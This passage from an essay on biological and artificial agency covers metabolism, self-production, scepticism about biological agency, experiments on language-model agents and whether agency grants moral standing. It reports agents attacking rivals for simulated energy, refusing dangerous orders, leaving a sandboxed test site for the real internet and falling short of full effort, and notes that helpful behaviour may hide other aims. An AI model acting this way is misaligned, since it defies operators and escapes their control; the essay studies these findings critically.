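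Another danger is defining agency as life. Rosslenbroich and colleagues count even metabolism and plant growth as forms of agency. If every living process is agency, calling an organism an agent adds nothing to calling it alive, and no experiment could find a nonliving agent.

Moreno avoids this by distinguishing the processes that make an organism what it is from those that manage its dealings with its surroundings, and counting only the latter as agency. This distinction is useful for cases like a dormant spore, which may be doing almost nothing but which we call alive because it could become active again. The spore has the potential for agency, but there is little reason to say it is exercising any.

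### Does a simulated metabolism count?

In Egbert and colleagues' simulation, a bacterium can lose the catalyst it needs to make more catalyst, like the cell in the earlier example. Whether this counts as metabolism depends on the sense of the word, and *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden, 1999) distinguishes three.

| Sense of "metabolism" | Virtual creature | Robot with a battery | Living cell |
|---|---|---|---|
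| It depends on energy to exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It has its own supply of energy to power its behaviour | Only in simulation | Yes | Yes |
| It also uses energy to build and maintain its body | No | No | Yes |

Boden asked whether virtual creatures could be alive, a possibility known as strong artificial life. They meet the first definition because they disappear when someone switches off the computer. In many simulations they also have an energy level that rises when they eat and falls when they move, but the electricity running the program doesn't come from their food. By contrast, the robot "tortoises" that William Grey Walter built around 1950 ran on batteries and returned to recharge them.

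Boden (1998), a longer version of the same paper, discusses Tom Ray's *Tierra*, which is a harder case. Its creatures are pieces of computer code that copy themselves and compete for memory. Some lose the instructions for copying and use those of other creatures instead. Memory is a real resource, and a creature can lose its place in it. But the creatures don't build or repair the processor that copies them, so they don't meet the third definition.

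Boden's third sense of metabolism is the one biologists normally use, and she concludes that even a detailed simulation of biochemistry doesn't meet it. This seems right, because the computer keeps working even if a simulated bacterium runs out of catalyst. But to conclude that the simulated bacterium isn't an agent, we would also have to assume that agency depends on metabolism, which is what the dispute is about.

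The third sense of metabolism also excludes Grey Walter's tortoises, but it is less clear that it should exclude every possible robot. Boden thinks this kind of metabolism requires complex biochemistry, because an organism has to make its own materials, store energy for times of shortage and deal with waste. A robot could in principle do all this with metal and batteries. Her reasons support requiring complex organisation, but not necessarily chemical organisation.

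Suppose engineers built a robot whose parts all wore out, including the tools it used to make new ones. It would have to collect scrap, make replacements and fit them before too many parts failed. If it stopped for too long, it would be unable to start again. Suppose the engineers also programmed it to collect red stones, which were useless to it.

Such a robot would show the difference between two kinds of norm. Failing to find a red stone would matter only to the designers, while failing to find a piece of scrap could leave the robot unable to maintain itself. Anyone who bases norms on self-production should accept that finding scrap is good for the robot, even though the robot contains no cells. To deny this, they would have to name another feature the robot lacks, such as an evolutionary history.

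Comparing this robot with one that had permanent parts could show whether skilful behaviour requires self-production, but not where the robot's norms come from.

### Scepticism about biological agency

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne reject the first step of the biological argument. They argue that natural selection explains why organisms seem to have goals, since organisms inherit the behaviours that helped their ancestors leave more offspring. If a bacterium's goals are just the outcomes that selection favoured, then "agency" is a new name for adaptation. DiFrisco and Gawne think that using the term to mean anything more wrongly attributes human psychology to the bacterium. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that using the term throughout biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to all life.

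They also say that the idea has no research programme, because it makes no testable predictions of its own. A stem cell normally develops into a more specialised cell. If one dies instead, they ask, was dying its goal? They argue that a goal can't explain an outcome if the outcome is the only evidence for the goal.

They are also not persuaded that bacteria must have a little agency because human agency evolved gradually. Birds evolved from wingless dinosaurs, but it doesn't help to say that those dinosaurs could fly a little.

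Their best example against self-production as the source of an animal's norms is *Antechinus*, a group of small marsupials. Males mate so frantically during the breeding season that they become anaemic, bleed internally and die soon afterwards. Males kept away from females live longer. If an animal's norms come only from maintaining itself, this behaviour counts as a failure, whereas selection can explain it if frantic males leave more offspring. Defenders could count offspring as a continuation of the animal's self-production, but the norm would then belong to a lineage rather than to an individual that has to maintain itself.

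In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Philip Ball agrees that the claim that physiology and natural selection can't explain agency would need strong evidence. But he says DiFrisco and Gawne are criticizing a broad range of views. Biologists can try to explain agency without treating it as an alternative to those explanations. A 2023 survey for the John Templeton Foundation compares agency to immunity and metabolism in this respect. Similarly, we can study how eyes see even though selection explains how they evolved.

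Fulda's approach offers a reply to the charge that goals are untestable. Like Kenton and colleagues, Fulda would test a supposed goal by intervening and seeing whether behaviour adapts. For example, the single-celled organism *Stentor roeseli* has several ways to avoid an irritant and switches between them in a non-random order. Such interventions let researchers test a proposed goal against behaviour they haven't yet seen. López-Díaz and Gershenson's proposed measures are another answer to DiFrisco and Gawne, although proposing measures is only the start of a research programme.

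These replies show that biologists can investigate agency, but not that agency explains anything selection and physiology can't. DiFrisco and Gawne are right to ask for evidence from anyone who claims it does. The definition of agency as a capacity to pursue goals doesn't depend on that claim, since a capacity can be real even if we can fully explain it.

Selection explains why bacteria swim toward sugar, while self-production explains what a particular bacterium stands to lose if it doesn't. If scientists assembled an exact copy of a bacterium from chemicals, the copy would have no ancestors but would need sugar just as much.

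### Which biological features matter most?

Some biological features have a much better claim than others to be more than a detail.

| Feature | Best reason to think it matters | Main reason for doubt | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon chemistry | Every organism we know of depends on it | Other materials might support the same organisation | Weak |
| Neurons | They allow animals to learn and plan | Bacteria pursue food without them | Weak |
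| Cells | They produce their own boundaries | Other things might do the same | Weak, apart from self-production |
| Evolution | It explains why organisms have the goals they do | An exact copy of a bacterium would have the same needs | Moderate as an explanation, weak as a requirement |
| Material turnover | A body that constantly replaces its parts has to keep working | A whirlpool constantly replaces its water | Moderate, as part of self-production |
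| Self-production | It gives a system a boundary and norms that don't come from a user | *Antechinus* males act against their own survival | Strong for the source of some norms, weak for skill in pursuing goals |
| Precariousness | It gives a system something to lose | A soap bubble is precarious but pursues nothing | Strong in combination with self-production |

Material turnover can be very fast. Cells power much of their activity with a molecule called ATP, which they constantly break down and remake. Rosslenbroich and colleagues cite an estimate that a resting person's cells turn over about 1.7 kilograms of it an hour, rising to 30 kilograms during intense exercise. But the whirlpool shows that turnover alone isn't enough. It also seems to matter that the organism does the replacing and depends on the result.

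Self-production has the strongest case because it can explain why some outcomes are good or bad for a system even if nobody designed or is watching it. This supports the first premise for needs such as food and warmth, but not for activities that don't help an organism maintain itself, such as the project of the man who parked in every space of his supermarket's car park.

The case for precariousness depends on whether a system must remain vulnerable to have goals. Someone who could no longer die or be injured would not need food and might lose many of their motives, but they could still want to finish a book or see a friend. If so, precariousness may explain how living things first came to have goals without being necessary for every goal they have now. Jaeger and colleagues would have to say that this person no longer had any reason to act, which is hard to believe.

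## Do present AI agents meet the criteria, and would that matter morally?

An agent built on a language model can work through a long task, choosing each step based on the last result, but it has no body to repair and doesn't need food. This makes it a useful test case for the computational criteria. Since 2025, researchers have measured how fully such agents use their abilities, how much influence they have, whether they protect a supply of energy, and what they do when nobody gives them a task.

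### Ability and effort

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MacDermott and colleagues' score, don't separate the two. They test a model on each part of a task, estimate how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compare that with what it actually does:

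GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model does everything it can, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and measurements are typically off by 10 per cent, so measuring each block many times helps. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the best pair 17.5. Suppose that when measuring is its only job, a model measures accurately enough to build towers averaging 17.2 centimetres, but the towers it actually builds average 16.5. Its score is its actual gain over a random pair divided by the gain it was capable of, which is 1.5/2.2, or 0.68.

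Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most fell short of full effort on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what it could have built. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the score seems to measure a fairly stable trait.

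A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. Animals also balance their goals against saving energy. A high score can mislead too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system may behave helpfully because doing so serves quite different aims. Researchers therefore need to look at a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

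### Influence on the world

Empowerment, the most information an agent's actions can transmit to its future observations, doesn't depend on any particular goal. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates a variant called effective empowerment, which measures the influence an agent actually exerts. It is the average mutual information I(A; S* | S), where S is the present state, A the agent's action, and S* the state a random number of steps later.

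Agents that reasoned before acting had more influence. In a small grid world, removing the instruction to reason cut their estimated influence from 0.19 bits to 0.01. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, the estimate fell from 0.29 bits to 0.09.

Song and colleagues also tested four models on copies of real websites. In three of the four domains, influence and success at tasks rose together, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth, an online shop, showed no such relationship, perhaps because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices. On a copy of Reddit, one model scored well for influence and badly for success because it left the test site for the real internet in 40 per cent of its attempts. In a separate customer-service test, small models scored highly for influence by making invalid requests that produced a variety of error messages.

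By this definition, an agent that always made the same choice in the same state would score zero, however well it steered. The agents' choices varied partly because Song and colleagues gave them different goals. The score therefore partly reflects how well an agent turns different requests into different results, so its correlation with success is less surprising.

In another experiment, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could start work. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated mutual information averaged 0.15 bits when an agent typed a valid password and slightly below zero when it typed an invalid one. The negative value is an estimation error, since true mutual information can't be negative. Song and colleagues suggest using jumps in this estimate to detect when an agent gains more access than anyone intended. But GPT-4o needed to log in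 to do its task, so the result doesn't show that it wanted influence for its own sake. The Self-Preserving Agent, by contrast, chooses its goals because they increase its empowerment.

### Running out of energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents in a simulated world where they die if they run out of energy. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and reaching an energy source adds 50. The instructions explain these rules and list the possible actions, including sharing energy, reproducing, and killing another agent to take its energy, but they don't tell the agents to survive.

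The agents looked for energy anyway. Masumori and Ikegami then tried two harsher tests. In one, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no source of more. In the other, an agent had to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of poison that, according to its instructions, would soon kill it. When the path was safe, all the models in this table obeyed every time.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
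|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of the two-agent trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have absorbed survival instincts from human writing.

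The evidence for an instinct is weak. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. If mentioning a game made no difference, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would still appear about 8 per cent of the time. An agent with no wish to live could also refuse to cross the poison, because it would expect dying on the way to make it fail at its task.

Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's change of behaviour suggests that its earlier attacks came from a genuine instinct. The opposite reading seems at least as good, because the extra sentence, which told the agent it was a player in a simulation game, didn't change how much energy it had or what would happen when it ran out. The change is therefore easier to explain if the agent was continuing a story than if it was regulating its energy. The instructions also mentioned dying and killing and asked the agent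 to describe its "thoughts and feelings", which invites a human kind of story.

The energy is only a number in the text. When it reaches zero, the simulation removes the character, but the model that produced the character's words works as well as before. These agents sometimes keep a variable within limits, as the homeostatic criterion requires, but the variable has no effect on the system that regulates it.

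### Agents without a task

Agents showed no comparable concern for survival in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, where the instructions didn't mention death. In 18 runs of ten cycles each, no agent tried to extend its session or asked for more capabilities, although the instructions didn't say when the session would end.

In seven runs the agents carried out projects. One agent, built on OpenAI's o3, read up on search algorithms inspired by ants, invented a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs in the program without being able to run it. In four runs the agents experimented on themselves. One, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its own notes instead and described the failed prediction as an exciting discovery. In the other seven runs the agents wrote philosophy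 about their own nature.

GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy in all three. Some of this consistency is unsurprising because the settings allowed little randomness, but Grok 4 produced all three kinds of behaviour with the randomness set to zero.

These agents generated goals that nobody had specified, and some pursued them for ten cycles. The study attributes this to the agents reproducing patterns from human text and to a trained tendency to complete tasks. This may well be right, but as with the border collies, where a motive came from doesn't settle whether the agents have goals.

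In a better test, researchers would secretly make the "energy sources" in Masumori and Ikegami's world drain energy, and give the agents enough trials to notice. An agent that pursued energy would learn to avoid them, while an agent that was only acting out a story about foraging would keep collecting them. Kenton and colleagues proposed the same kind of test for the mouse on ice.

Even good experiments may not settle the argument. In a survey of the philosophy of language models, Millière (2026) argues that disagreements about the nature of language and cognition underlie the dispute over whether these models have human-like capacities or only do shallow pattern matching.

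### Agents, or only "agentic"?

Researchers disagree partly about whether to judge agency by behaviour or by internal organisation. Wong compares those who judge it by behaviour to field biologists meeting a new species, and those who judge it by internal organisation to physiologists. The experiments on language models mostly examine behaviour, while several philosophers focus on internal organisation.

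Patrick Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that only reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward, produces agents, because only it is sensitive to instrumental value. A chess program trained this way can learn to give up a queen now because doing so helps it win later. Supervised learning, in which a system learns to match examples of correct answers, only improves each response separately. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin adds that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment may even act for reasons.

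A language model first learns to predict text, which is closer to supervised learning, and developers often then train it by reinforcement. On Butlin's account, reinforcement learning could turn the model into an agent. The structure of that training seems to matter, though. A model rewarded for completing a fifty-step task learns that some steps are useful only because of what they lead to, and it learns much less about this when rewarded for a single good reply.

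In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung thinks no single feature is enough and describes agency along five dimensions. Dung considers language models that only produce text, and the last column of the table extends this reasoning to a model that runs in a loop and can use software.

| Dimension | What it requires at a minimum | Model that only produces text | Model with tools, running in a loop |
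|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations | Yes; predicting text accurately | Yes |
| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour | No; it waits for a prompt | Partly; it continues once someone starts it |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without help | No | Yes, through software |
| Planning | Having learned that some outcomes are useful for later ones | Limited | Depends on its training |
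| Intentionality | Acting for reasons it can reflect on | Unclear | Unclear |

Dung counts one system as more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A bacterium starts its own behaviour and a language-model agent plans further ahead, so neither is more of an agent than the other. A single cut-off would hide this difference. However, *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) proposes a threshold for artificial agents, which has the advantage of giving a definite answer.

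Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, use "agentic" for systems that only give the impression of agency, including language-model agents. They reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present means organisms. They also argue that a language model is a machine for transforming large arrays of numbers, and that talk of its beliefs and goals adds nothing precise to that description.

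Describing a language model as arrays of numbers doesn't show that it lacks goals, just as describing a brain entirely in terms of ions crossing membranes wouldn't show that its owner lacks them. The criterion that excludes language models but admits bacteria is self-production, and anyone who finds it unconvincing has little reason to accept the distinction.

A related objection is that artificial agents only act on behalf of people. Wong replies that this kind of agency may depend on human agency, but the systems can still act. A lawyer who argues a client's case also acts without having chosen the goal, though the lawyer could have refused the case.

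In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) look for a position between accounts that overstate what systems like ChatGPT are and accounts that understate it. The three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set out in 2009 are hard for such systems to meet. A language model fails the individuality condition because it doesn't make or repair the computers it runs on. With tools, it partly meets the asymmetry condition, since it can change what information it receives next, but somebody has to start it. It seems to fail the normativity condition, because a failed task doesn't threaten the processes that keep the model running.

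### Does agency give a system moral standing?

A being has moral standing if it matters for its own sake, so that others can have duties to it. We may have a duty not to smash somebody's thermostat, but we owe that duty to the owner.

Most philosophers who write about this base moral standing on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that there may be another basis. Their argument has two premises, each of which they consider a realistic possibility:

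1. Robust agency is enough for moral standing, even without consciousness.
2. Some computational features are enough for robust agency, and some AI systems will soon have them.

They describe three levels of robust agency. An *intentional* agent sets and pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A *reflective* agent can also accept or reject its own desires, like a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes they didn't. A *rational* agent can ask whether its desires and actions are justified and adopt principles to live by.

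Each level of agency gives a different reason for moral standing. If satisfying an agent's desires makes its life go better whether or not it feels anything, then intentional agents can be better or worse off. Reflective agents can endorse their desires, which on some views makes those desires more fully their own. Rational agents can make agreements with one another, and in the tradition of Immanuel Kant they are owed respect because they are rational.

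Long and colleagues don't claim that any present system is a robust agent or that one soon will be. They ask for caution in proportion to the probability. Someone who gives the first premise a 20 per cent chance of being true, and the second a 50 per cent chance if the first is true, would give both together a 10 per cent chance. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further, arguing that the technology to create AI systems with wellbeing already exists.

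The weakest part of the argument is the claim that unfelt desires matter. Its supporters point out that many people think we can harm the dead, for example by burning a manuscript that an author wanted published. But the author once felt things and cared about the book, so the example doesn't show that we could harm something that has never felt anything.

Another thought experiment concerns "Vulcans", imaginary beings who are conscious but feel no pleasure or pain. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks it would be wrong to kill one. If he is right, pleasure and pain aren't necessary for moral standing, but since Vulcans are conscious, this doesn't show that agency is enough without consciousness. Long and colleagues recognise that consciousness and agency might be enough for moral standing only in combination.

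### Why the thermostat's bar is too low

Long and colleagues set aside the broad sense of "agent" that includes thermostats, although they say the view that even such agents matter morally deserves consideration. Dung is firmer that having goals in the minimal sense isn't sufficient for moral standing. Such goals are necessary for any interests based on agency, but it doesn't follow that those interests matter to the system.

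A further reason is that, according to the results about optimal control, many different goals fit the same thermostat equally well. There would then be no fact about what helped it, so a duty to help it would not require any particular action.

Loose criteria would also make it very easy to create things with moral standing. A laptop can run a million simulated thermostats. If each mattered even a millionth as much as a person, switching off the laptop might be as bad as killing someone. A defender of loose criteria could accept this, but most people would take it as a reason to adopt stricter ones.

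Those who want to raise it disagree about which feature of agency should carry the weight.

| Basis of moral standing | What a system would need | Evidence for present language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied desires | States that work as desires, not just behaviour that fits a goal | They pursue given goals, but it is disputed whether they have desires |
| Reflective endorsement | The ability to accept or reject its own desires | They write about their own motives; the experiments don't show that this governs what they do |
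| Something at stake | Desires built from simpler kinds of caring | Weak; running out of simulated energy doesn't affect the model |
| Sentience | Experiences that feel good or bad | Unknown; agency is at most indirect evidence |

Dung thinks reflective endorsement is the most promising way for agency to matter morally, because an agent that reflects on an interest and endorses it has something like an attitude of care towards it. A system that plans for long-term goals has more to lose by being destroyed, but the length of a plan doesn't determine whether its failure matters morally.

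*Something at stake* is closest to the biological argument. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, proposes that complex desires must be built from simpler ones. Systems such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, and perhaps language models, seem to lack this structure and so don't really care about anything. On this view, a language model might need to be built from different parts to have interests, however well it planned.

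If only felt experience counts morally, meeting the criteria for agency doesn't confer moral standing. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* describes sentience as arguably sufficient and possibly necessary for moral standing. But agency could still be evidence of consciousness. A 2023 list of possible signs of consciousness in AI, which Long and colleagues reproduce, includes learning from feedback in pursuit of goals, especially when the system responds flexibly to competing goals.

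Asking the models doesn't help establish whether they have experiences. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, six models rated the records of all 18 runs on a scale from 1 (no experience) to 10 (experience as rich as a human's). GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 gave their own records an average of 1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gave theirs an average of 8.3. Ratings of the same record could range from 1 to 9, depending on the judge.

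Someone who bases moral standing on desires has the different problem of working out whose desires count. The same language model can play many characters at once, each with different instructions. If one added sentence can change whether GPT-4o attacks another agent for its energy, it is hard to say whether the model wants to survive, whether only the character does, or whether neither has any desires.
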